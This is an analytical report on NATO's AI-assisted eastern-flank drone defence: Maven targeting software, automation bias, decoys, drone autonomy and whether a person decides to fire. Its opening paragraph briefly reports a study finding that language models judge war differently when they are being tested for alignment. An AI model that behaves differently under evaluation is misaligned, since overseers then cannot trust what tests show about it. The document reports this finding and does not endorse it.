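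These experiments don't show that a model inside Maven would push NATO towards war. The models played national leaders in invented crises, often with nuclear options, whereas V Corps wants help with briefings and terrain. The companies have also released newer models since, but good results from those may be hard to interpret. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgements about war change when researchers are testing their values.

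### Why people defer to the machine

NATO usually answers these worries by saying that a person makes the decision. The protection this gives depends on how often that person catches the software's mistakes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When it gave wrong instructions, about 65% of the responses followed them, although accurate instruments on the same display showed that the instructions were wrong.

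Professionals make these errors too, though the average effect seems smaller. In *Automation bias* (2012), Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, many from medicine, and found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment closer to air defence, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the effect may be larger or smaller among officers. The pattern is still a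 warning for NATO, whose short courses on Maven may bring many staff to just the level of knowledge at which people trust software too much.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews could have refused to fire, but they had little time to decide and little reason to doubt what the screen showed.

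Improving the software can let more errors through if officers then check its recommendations less carefully. Suppose Maven makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If officers catch 80% of the errors, 10 get through. If an update cuts the errors to 30 but officers catch only 40% of them, 18 get through.

Col. David has the opposite concern. He told Forces News that senior commanders understand the new tools but a "frozen middle" of his peers prefers PowerPoint, thinking he called dangerous. Reluctance and excessive trust can exist in the same headquarters, and officers whom David's team persuades to use Maven could come to trust it too much. Officers could guard against this by recording their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. Trainers could also insert wrong recommendations into exercises and publish how many the staff caught.

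Other NATO officers sound more cautious than David. Vice Adm. Morley told Janes that the alliance was "at the foothills" of understanding what Maven could do and needed to be careful about how it puts data in and takes it out.

### Decoys and responsibility

Russia would also try to deceive the software. Armies have long used inflatable or wooden tanks, and both sides in Ukraine have used decoys widely. Suppose a forest contains 50 real tanks and 50 decoys, and image recognition labels 90% of the tanks and 60% of the decoys as tanks. Of the 75 objects labeled as tanks, 30, or 40%, are decoys. Adding a heat sensor that accepts 90% of real tanks but only 30% of decoys cuts that share to about 18%. If Russia puts heaters in the decoys and they pass the heat check as often as real tanks, the share returns to 40%.

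Cross-checking works best when each sensor measures something expensive to fake, such as movement. A decoy that can drive 20 kilometres costs much more than one that stands still. Decoys fool human analysts too, but software may repeat the mistake across the whole border within minutes.

When a strike goes wrong, it may be hard to tell whose mistake it was. A Lithuanian sensor could supply the sighting, a Palantir program could fuse it, an application that a NATO officer built during a training course could rank it, and an American commander could approve the strike. The people responsible for each step might reasonably say that the error lay elsewhere. The usual answer, that the commander remains responsible, is clear, but it is fair only if the commander had the time and information to question the recommendation. A complete log would help investigators. It would have to include the version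 of each program, the data available at the time, the options that the software ranked lower, and how long the commander looked at those options.

### Dependence on Palantir

Worries about relying on one American company grew in October 2026. Ukraine reported that its Starshield satellite terminals, which use SpaceX's Starlink network, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, hampering its interceptor drones. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries. American and Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations, according to *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026).

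Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, told Gray that Maven was different. "There are no kill switches," he said, and neither Palantir nor the US government could turn the system off remotely. He also said customers could run it without Palantir's staff. His claims are plausible, since software on NATO's own classified network is harder to cut off from outside than a satellite service. But if Washington barred Palantir from supplying updates and repairs, Maven would gradually become less secure and less useful, even though it would keep running.

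The head of Germany's cyber command objected in April 2026 that it was "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Mosley replied that customers decide whether to involve Palantir's staff, who would be security-cleared citizens of the country concerned. NATO seems aware that the subject is sensitive. SHAPE's statement on the June milestone names Mistral and Meta but not Palantir, and The Times attributed the omission to allies' unease about the company.

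European alternatives exist but are less mature. France wants an operational version of its own platform, Arcadia, by mid-2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report. Germany has drawn up a shortlist without Palantir, and a person familiar with it expected the candidates to meet about 80% of the armed forces' needs within a year. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software but wants a European replacement within two years. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called the turn away from American technology reckless, according to Oren (2026), in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*. Karp has a commercial interest, but some European officials also say that no European product yet matches Maven's scale and experience.

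A system with 80% of Maven's functions may be enough for the EFDI if the missing 20% only adds convenience, but it would be far from enough if it lacked the ability to exchange targets with Poland. Using several national systems would protect the allies if any one supplier failed or withdrew, but the systems would have to identify objects consistently. If Maven labels an object a tank and Arcadia labels it a decoy, an officer has to decide which is right, possibly within a few minutes.

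## What the drones do by themselves

The EFDI would also put software aboard the drones, mainly because NATO doesn't have a million pilots, as Maj. Ben Schiff argued. TechRadar reported that the automation mostly covers "boring" jobs, such as hovering over an area and watching for intruders. Drones have done some of these jobs reliably for years, but others barely work outside demonstrations.

### The jobs that software can take over

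Taking off and following a route are the easiest tasks for a drone to do by itself. A person marks points on a map, and an autopilot compares the drone's position and tilt with the plan many times a second and adjusts the motors. Cheap hobby drones can do this. Some military drones complete the whole flight by themselves, from take-off to landing, which makes them reusable, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the think tank CSIS. People still have to plan the route, judge the weather and keep the drone away from other aircraft.

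On patrol, the same autopilot holds the drone in one place or flies it in circles, and battery life is the main limit. Suppose a drone can hover for 30 minutes and then needs an hour to recharge. Keeping one in the air at all times takes three drones, so posts every 10 kilometres along the 3,500-kilometre border would need 1,050 drones and almost 17,000 launches a day. If a pilot flew each airborne drone in eight-hour shifts, the patrol would need 1,050 pilots a day, most of whom would be watching empty forest. Automation would free nearly all of these pilots, but crews would still have to replace worn batteries and clear snow off the launch pads.

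Navigation gets harder when jamming blocks satellite signals. A drone can estimate its position by adding up its own movements, but small errors accumulate. An error of 2% of the distance flown puts it 400 metres off after 20 kilometres. The drone can also match its camera's view to stored images of the ground. Ukraine uses both methods in combat. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Steckler (2026) writes that camera navigation works best at high altitude and poorly in low visibility. The best systems combine several sensors, but these add weight and use power that a small drone can't spare. Low flights over snow-covered forest would probably be among the hardest cases, and a person would need to watch for drones that had gone off course.

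A drone recognises objects using the same general kind of neural network as Maven, but runs it on a much smaller computer. The best models for such computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler. In Ukraine, the distance at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, CSIS found. The software handles fixed categories such as "truck" fairly well, but is much worse at telling a wrecked vehicle from a working one, or a soldier from a civilian, so a person has to check. People can also deceive this kind of software, as US Marines once did when they got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

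The war has tested target-following more than any other AI function. A person marks an object on the screen, and the software keeps it in view and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Trench Art reported that this "terminal guidance" spread to short-range Ukrainian attack drones in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. The person still chooses the target, but once the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off, even if a bus drives into its path.

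Coordinating with each other is the least mature of the tasks drones do by themselves. In principle, drones in a swarm can share their positions and findings to divide up a search area and avoid chasing the same object. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells AI guidance for drones, called the state of swarming "overstated", Steckler reports. Swarms also depend on radio links between the drones, which an enemy can jam, and they still need at least one pilot.

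Steckler writes that all uncrewed systems still need a pilot, but Russia's V2U drone is probably an exception. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian specialists who examined V2U drones found none of the parts that an operator would need to control them. The drones appeared to choose their own targets and to use visual markings to fly in groups. They also caused civilian casualties, and Russia kept using them. This suggests that an army can already do without pilots if it accepts the resulting mistakes.

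### How many drones one person can supervise

To estimate how many machines one person can supervise, robotics researchers typically divide the time a machine can run alone by the time each check takes, then add one. If a patrol drone can fly alone for 19 minutes and each check takes one minute, an operator can handle 19/1 + 1 = 20 drones. The operator checks the first drone, then the other 19, and returns to the first just as it needs attention again. At that rate, a million drones in the air would need 50,000 operators at a time, compared with a million if each drone had its own pilot.

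Twenty drones is the maximum, because it leaves this operator no free time. If working out what each drone is doing takes an extra 30 seconds, each check lasts a minute and a half and the maximum falls to 13.

An operator can supervise far fewer drones during an attack. If each drone needs a minute of attention after every two minutes alone, one operator can handle three, so a team that was large enough before the attack can supervise only 15% of its drones.

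The estimate also assumes that the drones need attention one after another, but jamming or a raid would affect many of them at once. If all 20 raise an alert together and one person takes a minute to answer each, the last alert waits 19 minutes, long enough for an intruder flying at 180 kilometres per hour to cover 57 kilometres. If every alert must be answered within three minutes, one person can handle only three, so the 20 drones need seven people.

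Designers can reduce the problem. Software could merge 20 alerts about the same intruder into one, and a drone that gets no answer could hover or fly home, although flying home leaves a gap. The data backbone could also pass alerts to an operator in a quieter country, which would help in a local incident but much less in an attack along the whole border. NATO would therefore have to employ enough operators for the busiest ten minutes, which is expensive, or let the software do more by itself when a mistake would matter most. Whether that could ever include firing is a separate question.

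### The uncrewed zone

The planners want to use many of these machines in the uncrewed zone, the forward strip that an attacker would have to cross first. Lt. Col. Sam Rosenberg told Manea that the zone is meant to shrink Russia's advantage in numbers until NATO's soldiers can manoeuvre. If 30,000 attackers faced 10,000 defenders and the zone stopped half the attackers, the ratio would fall from 3:1 to 1.5:1.

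Rosenberg described three layers. In the detection layer, sensors and drones find and track the attackers. In the disruption layer, cheap attack drones and bomber drones then break up the attackers' formations. In the destruction layer, artillery, missiles and longer-range drones hit whatever remains.

NATO has not decided how deep the zone should be. In May 2026 Brig. Chris Gent told C4ISRNET that experiments were still under way and that the effective size varies with the terrain. In parts of Ukraine, the "kill zone", where drones quickly find and attack anything that moves, extends 15 kilometres or more from the front.

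Terrain determines how long an attacker stays exposed. A column driving at 30 kilometres per hour on an open road crosses 15 kilometres in half an hour. If marsh and forest slow it to 10 kilometres per hour, a zone five kilometres deep gives the defenders the same half hour. But trees hide vehicles from cameras and weaken radio links, so the defenders may accomplish less in that time.

Narva, an Estonian city of about 50,000, lies directly on the Russian border, so any strip there would have people in it unless the authorities evacuated it first. Brig. Gen. Jamie Murray, the deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told C4ISRNET that because Estonia wants "no Russian boots on our territory", the kill zone could conceivably be on the Russian side. The concept statement leaves that possibility open.

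Ground robots would work in the zone alongside the drones. German forces used some in Lithuania in September 2025, and a Latvian brigade tried them during the exercise Crystal Arrow in May 2026. Sawser's briefing calls for faster experiments focused on ground robots. These robots can carry heavier loads than small drones and stay in place without using much power. But driving is harder to automate than flying, because a ground robot has to deal with mud, ditches and fallen trees, while a drone in open air has little to hit. Steckler points out that Waymo's self-driving cars, which have large sensors and drive on carefully mapped streets, still need remote staff to help in difficult situations.

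Rosenberg said uncrewed ground systems could not yet take ground or manoeuvre particularly well. Milrem Robotics, an Estonian manufacturer, has proposed a robotic zone from Finland to Poland that would neutralise threats before they reach human forces, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Milrem Robotics presents a solution for robotised eastern flank defence*. This is a sales proposal and not NATO policy.

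Barriers would make the drones more effective. An anti-tank ditch delays an army only briefly, but vehicles queuing to cross it are easy targets. In the Latvian version, infantry and artillery support several layers of drones. Murray hopes the attackers will become exhausted and have to bring up fresh units, which are vulnerable during the changeover. Estonia is also buying more rocket artillery with a range of 290 kilometres, which could strike forces far behind the front.

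The zone would need many people just behind it to reload launchers, change batteries and recover broken robots. Brig. Gen. Thomas Lowin wants depots of weapons and ammunition for rearming the zone's defences, according to *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (Bondarieva and Tyshchenko, 2026). Russia would look for the depots and workshops as hard as it looked for the drones.

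### Merops, an interceptor already in use

Poland and Romania already have one of the initiative's machines, a counter-drone system called Merops. It is made by Project Eagle, an American company, and its interceptor drone is called the AS3 Surveyor. Ukraine first used the system in 2024. Each interceptor costs about $15,000 and can fly at more than 280 kilometres per hour, according to *Шесть стран НАТО закупают систему противодействия БПЛА Merops США* (Мамров, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Business Insider report.

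At these speeds, the last part of a chase is worth automating. An interceptor and a Shahed meeting head-on close at about 460 kilometres per hour, or 128 metres per second, so a pilot whose video arrives a quarter of a second late sees the target 32 metres from where it is. Software on the interceptor avoids the delay of the radio link. An interceptor that starts five kilometres behind the Shahed takes three minutes and flies 14 kilometres to catch it, so someone still has to detect the Shahed early and launch from the right place.

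A Merops interceptor costs $15,000, compared with the $5,000 assumed in the earlier example of a raid by 20 drones. Forty of them would cost $600,000, three times as much as the drones in that raid. But the example priced each drone at $10,000, and published estimates for a Shahed, the interceptor's main target, are usually well above that, so one interceptor probably costs less than one Shahed.

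American soldiers were training Polish and Romanian troops on Merops by October 2025, according to Army Times, which misspelled the name as "Merod". Romania's defence ministry announced in June 2026 that Merops was operational and part of the army's defences (MApN, *Sistemul anti-drona Merops a fost integrat in dispozitivul de aparare*). ForUA's *Румунія ввела в експлуатацію американську систему боротьби з дронами Merops* (2026) reports that the system had first passed testing and evaluation, and that it uses AI algorithms.

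Rosenberg said the army sent Merops to the Middle East to protect American forces within days of the United States going to war with Iran in 2026. He described the earlier experiments in Europe as encouraging. Newdick (2026) reported in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* that Merops was a formal US Army programme by October, a step that took 142 days. This is good evidence that the army values the system, but neither Rosenberg's remarks nor the Romanian announcement included a rate of successful interceptions.

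### What AI guidance has changed in Ukraine

Gent cited press reports that Ukrainian forces captured a position in April 2026 using only uncrewed systems, and told C4ISRNET, "We're not talking about science fiction." Ukraine had also attacked without infantry in December 2024, when it sent dozens of ground robots and FPV drones against Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi. Some of the robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns. They destroyed the positions, and the surviving robots returned, but people steered them all remotely, according to CSIS.

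An attack can therefore need an operator for every machine even if it puts no soldiers at the front. The April reports are impressive evidence that robots can spare soldiers' lives. The reports would support Schiff's argument about pilots only if a few people had controlled many robots, but Gent did not say how many operators took part.

The evidence on AI guidance is better. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers told CSIS that AI navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage a target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones a crew needs for each success falls from almost seven to between one and two. Soldiers can learn the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day, which would help an army that is short of pilots.

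The actual gain may be smaller for several reasons. The figures come from interviews, not a controlled test, and some interviewees sell the technology. Success often meant landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so precision was low. The assumed starting success rate may also be too low. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) cites Ukrainian sources that put the effectiveness of ordinary FPV drones at 20–50%. If a skilled unit already succeeds half the time, reaching 75% would raise its success rate by only half.

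A drone may also hit its target without disabling it. According to the same paper, crews need an average of 10 to 15 ordinary FPV drones to disable a heavily protected Russian armoured vehicle. In the paper's model, which uses illustrative values, 50% of attacks disable a standard vehicle without special defences, but only 19% disable a protected one that also has jamming and other counter-drone weapons. AI guidance can help against jamming, but not against metal screens.

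Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones puts the partly AI-guided Hornet's success rate above 80%. This is in the same range as CSIS's figure, but the channel is unlikely to know about every drone that crashed unseen.

AI guidance probably raises hit rates considerably, since jamming is one of the main causes of failure and terminal guidance counters it. A reasonable guess is that it doubles or triples hit rates for average crews. The sevenfold gain that the CSIS ranges would allow seems much less likely across a whole army.

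### How much of this would carry over to NATO

These figures come from a slow war of attrition, whereas the EFDI is meant to stop a quick seizure of territory. *Modeling the Lethality* argues that cheap FPV drones suit a mostly static front, where crews work 10 to 15 kilometres behind the line and receive steady supplies. In the first hours of a Russian attack, NATO's crews might have to move constantly and use whatever drones were already in the nearest depot.

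The paper estimates, on cautious assumptions, that disabling 450 protected armoured vehicles would take about 3,200 attacks with ordinary FPV drones. More capable weapons would cut this to about 1,000 attacks, but they cost €35,000 each instead of €1,000, which would raise the total from €3.2 million to about €36 million.

NATO's deputy commander in Europe, Air Chief Marshal Johnny Stringer, expects Ukraine to build more than 5 million drones in 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). Steckler found that the US programme Replicator, which was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, delivered hundreds. With fewer drones than Ukraine, NATO would depend more on each one succeeding, so it would benefit more from good guidance.

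Software trained to recognise vehicles in Ukraine may work badly on NATO's eastern flank. Near the front in Ukraine, most moving vehicles are military, whereas on a quiet day in eastern Latvia almost all of them belong to farmers, foresters and commuters. Ukrainian footage would help NATO train software to recognise Russian tanks, but the allies would need their own recordings of civilian traffic, in every season.

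Routine jobs such as holding a position or following a route should be the easiest to automate, because they depend little on what the enemy does as long as the drone can navigate. Automating them would also free up the most pilots. The weather is the main obstacle, since icing, fog and cold can ground small drones for days.

Ukraine's crews also find out within days when Russia changes its jamming, and their suppliers can update the software. NATO's drones would mostly sit in storage, so one bought in 2027 and first flown in combat in 2030 would need regular software updates, and probably a new battery, to be of much use.

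## Who may decide to fire

Officials have promised that a person will have the final say on whether an EFDI drone may strike a target. The promise comes from interviews and press reports, and it leaves questions open, such as whether it covers interceptors that chase other drones. NATO's principles and international law do not settle these questions, because neither requires a person to approve every shot.

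### What officials have promised

The phrase "final say" is TechRadar's wording from August 2026. Maj. Ben Schiff, whom it quoted, said more loosely that "the humans are deciding what the drone does". That could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer gives a drone an area and a type of target before take-off and leaves the rest to the software. In January, Gen. Thomas Lowin told Welt am Sonntag that any decision to use weapons would remain a human responsibility, AFP reported. A commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets, so Lowin's statement commits NATO to less than a human veto would. OECD's *NATO Plans AI-Assisted Drone Network to Bolster Eastern Flank Defense* describes people as controlling "targeting decisions" in general, but an AI wrote that summary, so it is not evidence of a broader promise.

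All these versions leave unclear whether the promise covers interceptors. Many people would accept automatic fire at a Shahed drone more readily than at soldiers, because the drone has nobody aboard. But if the promise covers only attacks on people and crewed vehicles, it will exclude almost every shot the system fires in peacetime.

One approval might also cover many targets. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the American definitions if it engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. A tank moving at 20 kilometres per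 hour could by then be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres, where the drones might find other vehicles that the commander never considered.

It is also unclear what a drone should do when it loses contact. Suppose an attack drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour loses its link 10 kilometres from a truck that an officer has approved as a target. The drone could turn back, continue towards the truck or look for something else to attack. Reaching the truck would take six minutes, during which the truck could drive into a village.

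The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported. Under the American rules, a semi-autonomous drone that loses contact may continue against a target its operator has already selected, but it must not select a new one. NATO officials do not appear to have announced an equivalent rule for the EFDI.

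The rules on who may decide to fire may not exist yet. In July 2026 Lt. Col. Sam Rosenberg, the initiative's lead planner, told Manea that "autonomy authorities", or permissions for what a machine may do by itself, were among the remaining gaps. He considered the gaps solvable, but his answer suggests that the allies had not agreed on the details a month before newspapers reported the promise.

### Three ways to divide the decision

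Specialists usually distinguish three arrangements by a person's place in the "loop" of decisions that lead to a shot. The most important practical difference is what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | The person's role | Existing example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each target or group of targets | Patriot air-defence system in semi-automatic mode | The weapon holds fire |
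| On the loop | Watches and can stop the weapon | Patriot in automatic mode; the Phalanx gun on warships | The weapon fires |
| Out of the loop | Launches the weapon and then has no further role | Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and attacks radars | The weapon fires |

Navies have used the Phalanx, an air-defence gun that can fire automatically, since 1980. Once its crew switches it to automatic, it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles on its own, because a person would often be too slow. However, it protects a single ship, usually with few civilians nearby, while the EFDI's weapons would fire over farms, roads and airline routes.

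The Patriot appears twice in the table because its crew can change the mode. Crews can also change the mode on many newer weapons. Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, according to Just Security. An army could remove that step by changing its instructions or a software setting, without changing how the drone looks.

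Even after a strike, outsiders may not be able to tell which arrangement an army used. A 2021 UN report described attacks in Libya by the Turkish Kargu-2 drone without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which its manufacturer disputes. NATO's promise would be similarly hard for outsiders to check unless the allies recorded each approval and let someone independent see the records.

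### Sixty tracks in five minutes

The planners put the time from detecting a target to striking it at three to five minutes. If 60 tracks appear on one operator's screen and the operator has the full five minutes, that leaves five seconds for each track. In that time the operator has to read the label, look for civilian aircraft nearby, check what is on the ground below and decide whether to fire. The officer who told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven would have 45 seconds for each at that rate.

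Critics argue that approval then becomes a formality. An operator can't gather new information in five seconds and can only accept or reject what the software displays. Experiments on automation bias suggest that most people would accept it. Suppose 57 of the tracks are hostile drones and the other three are a light aircraft, a medical helicopter and a police drone. An operator who approves everything is right 95% of the time but still orders fire at two aircraft with people aboard.

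If the operator instead takes 30 seconds per track, there is time to examine only ten. The weapons hold fire on the other 50 if the operator is in the loop, so the drones among them get through. If the operator is on the loop, the weapons fire at all 50, although nobody has examined them. NATO would have to choose between these failures in advance, and the promise of a human decision implies the first. But the leaked papers' slogan, which The Next Web reports as "See first. Decide first. Strike first.", suggests the second.

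Grouping the tracks would help. If 54 of them form five groups, each sharing a course, speed and engine sound, and six don't fit any group, the operator has 11 decisions to make and 27 seconds for each. But approving a group covers about ten objects at once, and these could include a light aircraft that happens to fly alongside. The software would therefore need to separate anything unusual, even if that means more decisions.

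Another solution is to allow automatic fire only at uncrewed targets. If software may fire on slow, low-flying drones over empty forest, and 50 of the 60 tracks meet that test, the operator has 30 seconds for each of the other ten. But software also decides which targets are uncrewed, and it can make mistakes. In 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down. Closing low airspace near the border to civilian flights would make this kind of error much rarer. It would not help with stray Ukrainian drones, which are uncrewed but friendly.

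NATO could also employ more operators. Six people would have 30 seconds for each track, but keeping six on duty around the clock at every post takes at least 26 people per post, each working a 40-hour week. That is a lot of people for a system meant partly to make up for a shortage of soldiers.

The best answer is probably to make part of the decision earlier, when there is more time. A commander could permit interceptors to engage propeller-driven drones below 500 metres, in one stretch of forest, for two hours, after checking that no friendly or civilian aircraft will be there. For uncrewed targets, this seems a more serious use of human judgement than 60 hurried approvals on a screen. This approach is much less convincing for weapons aimed at people, because a commander cannot know two hours ahead whether a soldier will be surrendering or a family will be on the road.

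### One country's sensor and another's weapon

NATO's members have not agreed on how much of this to automate. In May 2026 Brig. Chris Gent told C4ISRNET, in the outlet's paraphrase, that they have different levels of permission for "allowing autonomous sensors to fire effectors". Taken literally, that describes a weapon that fires on a sensor's signal without a person deciding, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise. Gent may have meant only that a sensor's report starts a process in which an officer decides. He also said the idea was for sensors to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries", which is just as ambiguous.

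Suppose a Lithuanian microphone detects a drone, and the nearest interceptor is in Poland. The Polish crew can use the microphone's report as a cue for where to look or as the basis for firing. A cue requires little trust, because the crew can confirm the target with its own radar. Before the crew can fire on Lithuanian data alone, the two governments have to agree on how accurate and recent the track must be, and on whether one kind of sensor is enough.

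The allies also have to agree on who declares a drone hostile. Lithuania may know it is a stray Ukrainian drone, while the Polish crew sees only an unidentified object. Someone then has to give the order to fire under a particular country's rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force. If Poland requires an officer's approval for every shot and Lithuania allows automatic fire at drones, Poland's stricter rule would presumably have to apply to a Polish weapon, wherever the target is.

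The interceptor may need to cross the border, so Lithuania has to permit armed Polish drones in its airspace. The governments should also settle in advance who investigates a mistake and who compensates the victims. And Lithuania needs a way to withdraw its report quickly if it finds an error after the interceptor has taken off.

Allies' crewed aircraft already shoot down drones over other members' territory. A Romanian jet shot one down over Estonia in May 2026, and an Italian jet shot one down over Latvia in August. But there are few such patrols, and the pilot can sometimes look at the target before firing. Extending the arrangement to thousands of ground-based weapons would require standing agreements, because officials could not negotiate each case while a drone was in the air.

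Governments place restrictions, which officials call national caveats, on the use of their forces. According to DroneXL, these have produced a patchwork of rules that slows the response to threats lasting only minutes. If ten interceptors in a kill web are within range of a drone but four belong to a country that forbids their use across borders, only six can take part, although all ten appear on the screen. The June proposal was to give Gen. Alexus Grynkewich more freedom to move equipment and set alert levels, and permission to fire is a separate matter.

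### Where a downed drone lands

In peacetime, even a correct identification may not justify shooting. "Do we shoot that drone down, where might it land," Gent asked, adding that the question had become very real in Latvia. A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour at a height of 500 metres would take about ten seconds to fall and could land up to 500 metres ahead, depending on air resistance. The interceptor or missile also comes down, and in 2025 a stray Polish missile destroyed a roof in Wyryki-Wola.

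Suppose a drone left alone has a 5% chance of hurting someone, and shooting it down over scattered farms has a 1% chance. Shooting is clearly better. But if the drone is an unarmed decoy that would probably land in a field, the chance if it's left alone might be only 0.2%, and then shooting is five times as dangerous as waiting. The officer rarely knows which case it is. Jamming doesn't avoid the problem, because an armed drone that has lost its navigation may come down anywhere.

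Governments face political pressure to fire. After a drone hit the fuel depot at Rēzekne in May 2026, Latvia's defence minister lost the job even though officials explained that they could not guarantee people's safety. Later that month, Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said his country was prepared to shoot down any aircraft that violated its airspace, even with expensive missiles, because "human lives are priceless", according to LRT's *Lithuania ready to shoot down aircraft violating airspace, says president* (2026). His reasoning addresses the objection about cost, but falling wreckage also endangers lives. Lithuania also could not lawfully fire on every aircraft that violated its airspace, because international aviation law forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

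Governments could map in advance the forests, lakes and fields where wreckage would do little harm. Crews could have standing permission to fire there but need a senior officer's approval near towns. The software could display the wreckage's likely landing area beside each track, which would help an operator with 30 seconds to decide more than a more precise probability score would.

### The Lithuanian "planning document"

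Particle.news' *Europe’s Eastern Flank Fast-Tracks AI Drone Wall Toward 2028 Operational Goal* appeared to show an eastern-flank government planning to remove humans from the first response. Its summary gives this as the stated goal of "a Lithuanian planning document" for a border shield with highly autonomous drones that can watch and strike.

The document is almost certainly a proposal from an opposition party. On 19 August 2025 the conservative Homeland Union presented a plan for a "drone wall" that contains nearly the same phrase, according to LRT's *Lithuanian Conservatives propose ‘drone wall’ for tech-first border defence, troop safety* (2025). The plan aimed "to remove humans from the first line of response" and let technology react faster than the enemy. It describes a 15-kilometre zone of sensors, radars and drones. Small attack drones would strike targets one to five kilometres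 away, and larger ones would attack headquarters and supplies up to 150 kilometres away.

The phrase could mean keeping soldiers out of danger or letting drones strike without human approval. The party's leader, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, a former defence minister, said "the first contact happens between technologies, not troops", which fits the first meaning and closely resembles NATO's uncrewed zone. The proposed AI system would also connect to human operators. But the party wanted drones to activate within seconds of detecting a target crossing the border, which leaves very little time for anyone to approve a strike. It is unclear from LRT's account whether an operator would have to.

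The proposal may still influence policy. Kasčiūnas said the government did not ignore his party's ideas, and the defence ministry had just announced a single defence line, three months after the party suggested something similar. But the government's known plans are more cautious. IntelliNews' *Lithuania plans AI-based air defence network after drone incursions* (2026) describes a surveillance network that would use AI to combine data from radars, cameras and mobile phones. The ministry is also working to train at least 100 people to operate interceptor drones. The defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said interception still relies heavily on human control, according to UNITED24 Media's *Lithuania Moves to Train 100 Drone Interceptors Amid Rising Shahed Threat*.

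### The rules NATO and its members already have

NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The responsibility principle, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. It does not require a person to approve each strike. The governability principle requires that people be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A drone that continues its attack after losing contact would have trouble meeting that standard. The principles are political commitments, and no court enforces them.

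The law of armed conflict applies to the EFDI as to any other weapon. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges countries to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Of NATO's 32 members, only the United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

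Each country reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results. Frequent software updates make these reviews harder. If a review takes three months and a new version arrives every four weeks, the drone will be about three versions ahead when the review ends. Networked weapons are also harder to review, because a Lithuanian sensor, an American fusion program and a Polish interceptor could each pass a national review without anyone examining the combination. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would be a sensible rule for the EFDI.

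American forces follow *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a Department of Defense directive issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. According to the department's summary, weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and must perform well in realistic tests. The wording is deliberately vague, and American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

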